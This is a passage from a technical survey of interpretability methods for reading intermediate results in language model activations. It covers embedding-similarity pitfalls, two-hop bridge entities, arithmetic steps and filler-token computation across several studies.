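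*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) provides some causal evidence for a change of this kind. Haim and McNamee gave Llama, Mistral and Qwen models questions such as "What month is four months from March?" Pushing the starting month's activation towards another month changed the model's preferred answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Pushing the last token's activation towards another answer changed it mainly in the last third. But they built these directions from average activations, so the experiment doesn't test embeddings directly. The two interventions also acted on different tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of position.

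A result from Gemma is less encouraging for comparisons with input embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its unembedding, so the logit-lens directions that Zahedi and colleagues used for their edits are also input embedding directions. When they replaced one country with another along these directions, at the country's own token, the model gave the new country's capital in only 6% of cases at the best layer, layer 1. Copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new country worked in 99% of cases. After a single layer, most of what the model will use about a country already seems to lie outside the direction of that country's embedding.

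An intermediate result is also not the current token, and usually not the next one, so it isn't obvious that the model should store it in the format of the embedding or unembedding matrix. In a tied model, a high score for "Texas" doesn't show whether the activation represents Texas as the present topic or as the next word.

### The common direction

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains why a cosine means little by itself. If randomly chosen pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, then 0.95 is a poor match. Random pairs can have such high cosines because a model's activations tend to share a large common component. The size of this effect depends on the model. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last activations of different prompts have an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral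 models and about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

Embeddings can share a component too, so it helps to separate the parts. Let μ be the average activation at a layer and x the rest of h. Let m be the average embedding and y the rest of e. Then

h·e = (μ + x)·(m + y) = μ·m + μ·y + x·m + x·y

The term μ·m is the same for every value and every cell in the layer. The term x·m raises or lowers the scores of all values in a cell by the same amount, and μ·y raises or lowers a value's score by the same amount in every cell. Only x·y depends on both the cell's activation and the value. Subtracting both averages before computing the cosine removes the other three terms.

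For example, if the average activation is (10, 0) and the average embedding is (2, 0), the embeddings of 81 and 71 might be (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The activation (10, 1) then has a cosine of 0.99 with 81 and 0.94 with 71, which are close. After subtracting the averages, the activation is (0, 1) and the embeddings are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the cosines are 1 and −1. Real vectors have far more components, and the differences are much less clean.

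Comparing against matched wrong values solves part of the same problem without averages. The difference between the dot products for 81 and 71 in one cell no longer contains μ·m or x·m, but it still contains μ·(y − y′), where y′ belongs to 71. So 81 could score higher in that cell only because it scores higher everywhere. To remove this term, one can run a second problem in which da is 71 and check whether 71 now scores higher than 81.

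Subtracting the mean doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's activations for demographic groups with survey data. Mean subtraction raised the correlation over all pairs of groups at layer 17 from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, which was the comparison that mattered. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few components with very large values can also dominate the cosine similarity. These components may vary between tokens in ways that the mean doesn't capture.

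A more precise subtraction uses nearly identical prompts. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in one digit, then subtracted the ten copies' average activation from each copy's activation. A probe trained on the results could identify the digit at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three models. A probe given one prompt at a time reached at most 27%, where chance is 10%. We could also do this subtraction before computing cosine similarity. But the model had only copied this digit from the question, and Merin found such traces for every token he varied, including an irrelevant colour word. If we change an input so that da changes from 81 to 71, a difference between the activations may reflect only the changed input.

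### Setting a cutoff

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. This underestimates the spread for real vectors, which don't fill the space evenly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the cosines between what neighbouring Llama layers added at unrelated tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice as large. Its cutoff of −0.1 for meaningful opposition between layers was therefore about three standard deviations from the average.

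For intermediate results, the equivalent would be to score many wrong values and measure how much their cosines vary. Even a cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean is too low if a high score in any cell counts as a match. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a wrong value exceeds that cutoff in about one cell in 740, or almost two cells on average in a grid of 1,360. It is fairer to compare the right value's highest score anywhere in the grid with the highest score of each wrong value.

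### Which values to look for

Many values have no single embedding. Merin's two Qwen2.5 models and two Ouro models give each digit its own token, so they have no vector for 81. The digits "8" and "1" are both common, and finding them separately wouldn't show that the model had combined them into 81. Zahedi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only words that were single tokens. A value can also have several embeddings. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens and accepted "eleven" and "eleventh" as well as "11".

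Numbers close in value probably have similar embeddings, since they occur in similar texts. An activation that contains only a rough estimate of da might then score well for 80, 81 and 82. Numbers that share a digit may also have similar embeddings. When Merin's probes were wrong, their answers were no closer to the true digit than random guesses, which fits a code for individual digits better than one for magnitude. If the model uses a digit code, 71 and 91 could be harder to tell from 81 than 80 is. The wrong values used for comparison should therefore include both near neighbours and numbers that share a digit.

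Words with several meanings cause a similar problem. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that all senses of "bug" share one unembedding row, so a logit can't separate the software fault from the insect. A search for the state of Washington would also pick up the city and the president.

The most basic limitation is that the researcher must know the candidate values in advance. For example, the expression 3da − 79 equals 6ab − 142, so a model could compute 6 × 51 = 306 and subtract 142 to get 164. It would never compute 81 or 243, and a researcher searching only for 102, 81 and 243 would find nothing. The logit lens covers the whole vocabulary and could return 306, provided it is one token. The researcher could also compare an activation with every embedding and take the nearest, but this loses the main advantage of a short list, which is detecting values represented too weakly to rank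 near the top.

### What researchers have tested

Few published studies seem to use embedding similarity to look for intermediate results that the model doesn't write out. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues, for instance, looked for such results in arithmetic with the logit lens and a probe instead. Most of the evidence for comparing activations with embeddings concerns the current word or the next one.

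The closest test is in *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), which split words that normally form one token into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at the last piece with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the original word's embedding was the nearest in over 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93% of the words. Cosines gave similar results to dot products. The prompt never contained the token "cats", so the model must have assembled the word from its pieces.

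They also introduced typing errors into words, and the nearest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. This is closer to an intermediate result, since the altered word does not contain the correct spelling. But recognising a misspelled word is much easier than solving an equation, and the prompt still contains most of the correct word's letters. The success rate fell in later layers, possibly because the activations came to represent the next token instead.

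In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) read the next token, which is the answer itself rather than a step towards it. They gave GPT-2 XL English idioms with the last word missing and applied the logit lens to the last token's activation after each layer. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output, so this amounts to taking dot products with the words' embeddings and applying the softmax. The probability of the idiom's real last word typically rose at almost every layer.

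Brunello and colleagues give one example of a value that the model failed to write. A Mistral model asked to reverse 13843234 wrote a 3 where the next digit should have been 8. Decoding the perceptrons' outputs at that point showed an 8 in the fourth-last layer. When the researchers replaced the 3 with an 8 along the embedding directions, the model wrote the right digits plus an extra one at the end. This is suggestive, but the 8 was part of the answer, not an intermediate result, and the model had already begun to write.

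Some studies compute the cosine with a direction derived from labelled examples instead of an embedding. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) averaged a model's activations over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages. They then computed the cosine between this direction and the activation for a new question. Such a direction can detect an answer in whatever format the model stores it, but it can also pick up anything else that differs between the two groups of questions. An embedding is fixed before the researcher sees any activations, so these differences can't affect it, but it will miss a value that the model stores in another direction.

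## Unstated facts in two-step questions

Intermediate results are hard to look for in equations because a model may rearrange the steps or store a number digit by digit. Two-hop questions, such as asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, avoid most of these problems. The bridge entity, here "Texas", is a single known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a lens that returns it isn't just picking up the input or the upcoming output. The other 49 states can serve as wrong values for comparison. Researchers can check that the model knows both facts by asking about each separately. Edits also have a specific expected result. If the model looks up the capital from the state, replacing Texas with California in its activations should change the answer to Sacramento.

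The weakness of these questions is that their entities are related. "Texas" may appear above "Dallas" only because the two are associated, and a model may link Dallas to Austin directly.

### Early readings with the logit lens

In early 2024, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to 45,595 two-hop prompts in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They took each reading at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" for Stevie Wonder. Their recall score for an entity is the log of the probability that the lens gives to the first token of its name, here "Stevie". The score means little alone, so they compared the original prompt with one that changed either the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Neither new phrase describes Stevie Wonder, so the original prompt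 should give him a higher score if the model identifies the singer. By chance, the original would score higher half the time.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, changing the song lowered the score in up to 71% of cases, and changing the relation lowered it in up to 63%. The 63% is probably the better evidence. The song's title stays in the prompt when the relation changes, so a mere association between "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder can't explain the difference. That figure also comes from layer 20, while the 71% comes from layer 31, the last one (counting from 0). At layer 31, the score is the model's probability of writing "Stevie" next, and no layer remains that could pass the name on to a later token.

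For the second hop, they altered the activation to raise the recall score and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60% of cases, against 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together in about 40%, against 25% by chance. But two independent effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide in 42% of cases, so the joint figure doesn't show that recalling the singer leads to recalling the mother.

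Results varied a lot between question types. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects occurred together in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop, but not at the second.

### Where each hop appears

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) examines at which layer and token each hop produces its result. The study tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, it dropped any question that a model could still answer with a part missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

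They used Patchscopes, a method that makes the model describe one of its own activations, instead of the logit lens. The researcher saves the activation at "Imagine" and uses it to replace the activation of a placeholder at the end of a second prompt. Before the placeholder, this prompt lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the model continues with "John Lennon", the reading counts as a success. Unlike a lens, this method can return names of several tokens.

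The table gives the share of questions for which the method found each entity, and the average layer at which it first did so. The bridge readings come from the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and the answer readings from the last token of the prompt ("is").

| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
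| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity (the unstated answer to the first hop) appears earlier than the final answer, as two-hop reasoning requires. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model resolves the first hop at the first entity's position, passes the result to the last token, and resolves the second hop there.

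The exact layers are less certain. An inserted activation still passes through the remaining layers of the second prompt, and these may finish identifying Lennon. The method therefore finds the layer at which an activation contains enough information to identify him, which may come before the model has done so. But Biran and colleagues note that the bridge entity was not among the top words of a direct vocabulary readout in the early layers, so the logit lens would have found it much later or missed it.

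### Why two-hop answers fail

The wrong answers in the table are more puzzling, because Biran and colleagues included only questions for which the model knew both facts. They attribute these errors to the fixed order of the layers, which limits any layered model. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife.

They tested this with *back-patching*. They took an activation from a later layer, substituted it for the same token's activation at an earlier layer, and ran the model on from there. If Lennon had emerged too late, this would let the layers that retrieve facts about his wife run again with Lennon already represented. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, some choice of the two layers produced the correct answer.

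This shows that the model often had the information it needed and lacked only further processing. The method can't be applied directly as a repair, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and a single success among the pairs tried is enough to count. The timing data only partly support the explanation. For wrong answers, the bridge entity emerged 0.2 to 3 layers later in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two.

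Some failures seem to come even later. In 33–65% of the cases where the models answered wrongly, Patchscopes could still decode the correct answer at the last token. The scoring was generous, since any of three generated texts could count, but the result suggests that a model can complete both hops and then output something else. The explanation in *Back Attention* (2025) fits this result better. It places many failures at the stage where the model extracts the requested attribute, and says they come from conflicting logits, meaning that other candidates also receive high scores.

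As a remedy, *Back Attention* proposes letting lower layers attend to the activations of higher layers at other tokens. This improved the accuracy of five language models on five reasoning datasets. Much like back-patching, it gives lower layers access to results from higher layers, so its success doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both may well be right for different questions.

### Questions without shortcuts

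Deleting part of a prompt catches only some shortcuts. A model might have read a text that mentions both the first entity and the answer and learned a link that only the complete question triggers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) therefore also checked training data. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or because the United States is a good guess.

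The SOCRATES dataset has 7,232 two-step questions of 17 types. It excludes questions whose first entity and answer appear together in training corpora, and uses relations that make the answer hard to guess. It also excludes cases in which a model could still guess the answer or exploit a partial match. The dataset was used to measure how often a model that knew both single facts could combine them without writing out any intermediate steps.

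The best models tested did this for 80% of the questions with a country as the bridge entity, but for only about 5% of those with a year. The result for countries is strong evidence that models can do two-hop reasoning without a memorised shortcut, though the result for years shows that they can't do it with every pair of facts they know. One possible reason is that texts very often state facts about a named country, such as its capital or currency, whereas few start from a year and describe what happened in it.

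Their analysis of the models' activations is consistent with this. The bridge entity was represented more often in the types of question that models answered well, as we would expect if the models compute the bridge entity and use it. But this is a correlation across types of question, and some kinds of bridge entity may be easier to detect. For instance, a country's name is often one token, while some models split a year into several.

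### Texas at two tokens

Zahedi and colleagues edited the activations of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it to find out in which cells the model uses the bridge entity. The prompts were questions of the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". There were 46 about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, with a country in place of the state. The model answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others correctly, and the experiments cover only these. Most of its wrong answers were the bridge entity itself, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, which also suggests that the second hop is harder.

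They read each cell with both the logit lens and the J-lens. At the city's token, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, and the country from layer 15. With the logit lens, the state and country entered the top five only at layers 22 and 24, respectively. A wrong state, taken from another question, never entered either lens's top five at the U.S. city tokens. The general topic of states therefore can't explain why the correct state appeared, but a learned association between the city and its state still could.

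The J-lens's top words for the end of the Dallas prompt show how misleading a single cell can be:

| Layer | state | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | of | Arizona | Texas | Austin |
| 28 | Pennsylvan | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
| 25 | of | Arizona | Dallas | Texas |
| 23 | Michigan | Florida | Dallas | Illinois |
| 21 | Illinois | Maryland | Dallas | Illinois |
| 18 | counties | municipali | Dallas | city |

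The state names above "state" and "containing" presumably reflect only that the sentence concerns some state, since both words come before "Dallas". Even above "is", Illinois appears at an earlier layer than Texas. Above "Dallas", the top word remains "Dallas" until layer 27, although Texas is among the top five from layer 6.

At the last token, the J-lens showed the state (median layer 23) before the capital (median layer 27) for 92% of the U.S. questions, which is the order we would expect from two hops. For 77% of the questions about other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, which looks more like a memorised link between city and capital.

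The edits gave a different picture. To replace Texas with California in a cell, Zahedi and colleagues computed

h′ = h − (h·d_old) d_old + s |h·d_old| d_new

where d_old and d_new are the J-lens directions for the two states, scaled to length 1. If the activation has a component of 3 along the Texas direction, the edit removes it and, with the strength s = 4 that they used, adds 12 along the California direction. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

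At the city token, this swap produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs at layer 21, and the new country's capital for 98% at layer 18. For the Dallas question, the model gave Austin a probability of 92% before the swap and Sacramento 89% after it. The swap worked about as often as copying the entire cell from a prompt about a city in the new state, while random edits never worked. Swapping the city's name, Dallas for Oakland, worked for only 65% of the U.S. pairs and 85% of the others, so the answer seems to depend more on the state or country in that cell than on the city's name.

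The 98% is strong evidence against the idea that the model relies only on a memorised link for cities outside the U.S., despite the order of the readings at the last token. Such a link may still contribute when the model is unedited, since an edit that inserts the new country at four times the old one's strength might overpower it.

The same swaps worked for only 38% and 25% of pairs when made with logit-lens directions. This may partly explain the weak second hop in Llama 2, because Yang and colleagues raised the bridge entity's logit-lens score and so may have pushed the activation in a direction that later layers hardly use.

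### The handoff

From some layer on, the city token no longer matters, because later tokens have taken over the information. Zahedi and colleagues call this the *handoff*. They located it by copying single cells from the run about Oakland into the run about Dallas:

| Cell copied from the Oakland run | Up to layer 24 | From layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| City token | answer changes | no effect |
| Last token | no effect | answer changes |

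Attention reads the activations of the layer below, so a change to the city cell at layer 24 can reach the last token only through attention in layer 25 or higher, and a change at layer 25 only through layer 26 or higher. The change at layer 24 alters the answer and the change at layer 25 does not, so layer 25 makes the last transfer that affects the answer. Copying the last token's cell at layer 24 has no effect because layer 25 still transfers the needed information from the unedited Dallas cell.

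The depth of the handoff varies. In prompts that listed five countries with their capitals and then asked about Russia, it happened at layer 22. Copying in the activation from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" when done at layers up to 21, but the answer stayed "Moscow" at later layers.

In the Dallas question, Texas becomes the top word at the "Dallas" token at layer 28, three layers after the handoff. A heatmap that shows only top words therefore displays Texas there only after that position has stopped affecting the answer. Texas ranks lower in the layers where the edit shows that the model uses it. With the logit lens, Texas doesn't reach the top five until about layer 22, which leaves only a few layers in which to read it before the handoff.

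Texas is also readable at the last token, where it enters the J-lens's top five at layer 23 and is the top word at layer 25. But swapping it there produced the new capital for at most 8% of the U.S. pairs and 22% of the others. For the Dallas question, the edited model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token.

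This seems right for the part of the activation that the J-lens reads. But the answer "California" suggests that the edit at the last token pushed the model toward saying that word next, which could hide a smaller effect on the lookup. The last token might also represent the state in a form that the J-lens does not capture. The result does not fit well with the account by Biran and colleagues, in which the bridge entity moves to the last token, where the model resolves the second hop. Their evidence is that the answer first becomes decodable at that token, which is equally consistent with attention fetching information about the capital from the city token. The two studies also used different models, so both accounts could be correct.

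### Exchanging the bridge in Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar experiments on much larger models, with more varied questions. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and the J-lens returns "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the top answer became "6".

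They repeated this for 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They applied each swap at all tokens at once, so the experiment shows that the model uses the bridge entity but doesn't show in which column it does so.

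The model appears to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would insert the new answer directly. If the swap worked only this way, it should take effect at the same depth as a swap of the answers themselves. When both swaps were applied over different ranges of layers, the swap of the bridge entity took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%.

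The researchers also checked whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of what the model represents about a bridge entity. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the entity without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the entity in different ways and subtracting the average for all entities. They then split this vector into a sum of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part explained about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-lens part at its original values, the success rate fell to 6%.

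Another test on Sonnet 4.5 removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but barely affected accuracy on simple classification and multiple-choice tests. Two-hop answers therefore seem to depend on these directions in general, not just in the examples where a swap succeeds.

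The 70% for Claude and the 92–98% for Gemma aren't comparable because the Gemma questions all concerned capitals and the Gemma swaps used a higher strength. Success also depends heavily on the kind of word swapped. When the prompt named its subject, as in "the capital of France is", swapping one country for another in Claude worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words worked in none of 48. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the model may either handle small numbers entirely outside the J-lens directions or use directions that don't match those of the number words. The gap resembles the one that Yang and colleagues found in SOCRATES between countries and years, but a failed swap can result from a flaw in the tool rather than an error by the model, unlike a wrong answer to a two-hop question.

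## Unwritten values in arithmetic

The correct answer to "2 + 3 * 3 =" is 11. Multiplication comes before addition, so a model that works in steps should first get 9 and then add 2. A model that worked from left to right would get 5 and then 15. Neither 9 nor 5 appears in the prompt or in the correct answer, so if a lens returns 9, the model has probably multiplied first.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues searched for unwritten intermediate values in Meta's small instruction-tuned model Llama 3.2 3B. They built 8,547 expressions from three numbers between 1 and 9 and two operators, one plus or minus and the other times or divided by. The order of the operators and the brackets varied, and every step gave a positive whole number. They searched only the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly. After each layer, they checked whether the intermediate value, in digits or as a word, was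 among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens.

The intermediate value appeared in the model's activations for 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts (63.6%), always in layers 16–27 and most often around layers 18 and 19. For example, 12 appeared before the answer for "(8 + 4) * 2 =". It isn't clear how strict the criterion behind the 63.6% is, because the method section describes a top-ten rule while the results describe the value as the top-ranked token. There is also no comparison with wrong values, such as 5 in the first example. The rules for building the expressions allow cases like 3 * 1, where the intermediate value is already in the prompt.

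The results for individual components are clearer. Applying the unembedding to the outputs of attention and of the perceptron, at the layer where the value first appeared, showed that the value became the top-ranked token only after the perceptron in every case. This is consistent with attention bringing the numbers together at one token and the perceptron then doing the calculation. Setting attention's output to zero at layer 0 made the model get 95.7% of the expressions wrong, while doing so after layer 19 had little effect. Zeroing attention also made the intermediate value harder to find, but the paper's text lists layers 5, 11 and 19 as having the largest effect, while a figure caption lists layers 9, 13 and 19.

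A value could be present without ranking in the top ten, so Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict it. The probe did well at every layer after layer 0, long before the logit lens showed anything. This may show only that the activation holds both inputs, because the probe could be doing the arithmetic itself. If an activation holds two numbers a and b separately, a + b is a linear function of them, so a linear probe can add them. It can also approximate their product. For numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 9, 5a + 5b − 25 explains 88% of the variance in the product (for 7 × 6 it gives 40 instead of 42). The logit lens isn't trained on the correct values, so finding them with it is better evidence that the model calculated them.

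They also tried to change the order of operations by exchanging components of the vectors above "+" and "*" at layer 0. For "3 + 4 * 5 =", this should change the answer from 23 to 35, the left-to-right result. They report several successes, but they chose the components by how much each one raised the score of the answer they wanted, so this is weak evidence that the model normally stores the order of operations there.

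### Several steps at one token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a longer calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Solving it requires computing 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. The researchers used the J-lens to track the rank of each number at the last token position.

None of the three numbers was visible in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. The model could have reached 49 without computing 21, for instance by computing 4 × 2 + 17 × 2 = 8 + 34 and adding 7. The appearance of 21 therefore suggests that the model followed the brackets.

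A lens can also show a value after the model has stopped using it, as happened with Texas in Gemma. The researchers therefore ran activation patching experiments and report that the depths where the J-lens showed the values were also the ones that causally affected the calculation. This is good evidence for the order of the steps, though the published example covers only one form of arithmetic expression.

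It is less clear whether models calculate with the J-lens directions for numbers. In the earlier experiments on Claude, swapping number words stated in the prompt never gave the intended answer. Swapping numbers that Claude had worked out itself was more successful. Claude read a passage and had to give the first letter of the word for a line's length in characters. For a length of 46, it answered "F". When the researchers replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, at all tokens, it answered "S". The answers followed the swap reliably across eleven passages. Claude never wrote the length itself, so the number was an intermediate result that the model used.

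Values can also appear above text unrelated to the problem. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Above "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens returned "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and then "edly", the rest of the word. Without such an instruction, the target values almost never appeared. The logit lens also returned "nine" and "seven", but not "arithmetic".

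This capacity has limits. When Claude had to think about something like citrus fruits while also solving the problem, the two rarely appeared at the same token. When one was in the J-lens's top ten, the other was there too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. The answer to the problem showed up somewhere in the copied sentence 72% of the time, down from 95%.

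### Why meaningless text can help

In the copying task, the words the model wrote contributed to the sum only by giving the model more token positions at which to calculate it. Filler tokens, such as dots, add positions in the same way within the prompt.

Each filler token adds a column to the grid of activations but no rows, so the longest chain of dependent steps still can't exceed the number of layers. The extra columns let the model look up several facts in parallel and give it more places to store the results.

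Older models didn't benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and others in which replacing a chain of thought with dots gave commercial models no advantage. Later work showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. Greenblatt then found that recent models gain from filler without such training. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that it had to answer directly.

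Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine the activations of Claude models, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks, and the table gives the accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
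| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Each prompt told the model to give only the answer and began with five solved examples that contained the same kind of filler. In the first task, Brauer and colleagues kept only facts that the model stated correctly at least three times out of four, so missing knowledge explains few of the errors. They gave Kimi K2 slightly easier equations because it did so poorly on the original ones.

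Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, by about ten points in the one-fact task, and very long fillers made the results worse. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we should expect if the model uses the filler positions to calculate, because activations at tokens before the question can't contain any information about it. This result also rules out the possibility that any longer prompt would have helped.

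Counting as filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the sum of two facts by three points. It turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so it must also have turned several percent from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved a little with filler on the letter task (from 43% to 47%) but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on the sum of two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When asked to write the filler itself and not reason in words, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with counting.

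### Where the values appear

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every cell above the filler to see what the models compute there. They considered only number tokens and recorded how often the top-ranked number was exactly the value they were looking for.

When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two atomic numbers with ten dots as filler, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later positions. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek with other kinds and lengths of filler. Without filler, the sum was readable at the last token, but the two atomic numbers were only weakly readable and were not separated by position.

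For each of the three values, a J-lens built for DeepSeek V3 had its highest success rate in the same cell as the logit lens, and the two rates were within two points of each other. The J-lens's correction, which made a large difference for Texas in Gemma, thus hardly matters here. One likely reason is that both lenses ranked only numbers, so unrelated words couldn't lower either success rate.

The equations are better evidence of calculation because the model can't recall their values. In the example above, the intermediate results are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Without filler, DeepSeek formed values like these at the last token, with earlier steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, much as Opus did with 21, 42 and 49. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each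 value appeared in its activations just before the token where it wrote that value.

Brauer and colleagues therefore think that the calculation above filler resembles the model's ordinary direct answer, spread over more columns, more than it resembles a silent chain of thought. They base this on a visual comparison of one task, with 500 problems per condition, and don't claim that the underlying algorithms differ. Their interpretation does fit the argument about the grid, though, since the dots add no layers.

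The attention weights show how the dots could help anyway. In layer 40 of DeepSeek, 15.8% of the last token's attention went to the question when there were no dots. With dots, only 3–4% went to the question, and 13% (for 10 dots) or 18% (for 100) went to the dots. The dots attended to the question and to each other, so the last token seems to get much of its information about the question through them. But attention weights show only where a token reads from, and the answer might not depend on what it reads there.

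### Transplanting the filler

To test this, Brauer and colleagues moved the contents of the filler from one question to another. At every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token, which the model stores in its *KV cache*. The *key* determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the *value* is what they receive from it. The researchers ran the model on two questions, a donor and a target. In all layers, they replaced the keys and values at the target's filler tokens with the donor's, then had the model produce an answer from the target's last token. That token could still attend to the target's own question, but the filler's keys and values came from the donor.

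The one-fact task used 500 pairs of questions with the same given number but different facts. If the target question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), the donor question might be the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the target's possible next tokens. The donor's answer became the model's actual answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the model had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

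The equation test used 409 pairs with the same final operation but different values of the middle variable, such as 81 and 71 for da. The transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, to the donor's answer in only 6% and to some other number in about 28%.

The sum of two facts allowed a more precise test because the two atomic numbers are readable above different dots. The donor and the target shared one element and differed in the other. The 50-dot filler contained 53 tokens. The researchers transplanted either all of them, only those above which the differing number was readable in more than 15% of examples, or only the rest.

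| Differing number | Tokens transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
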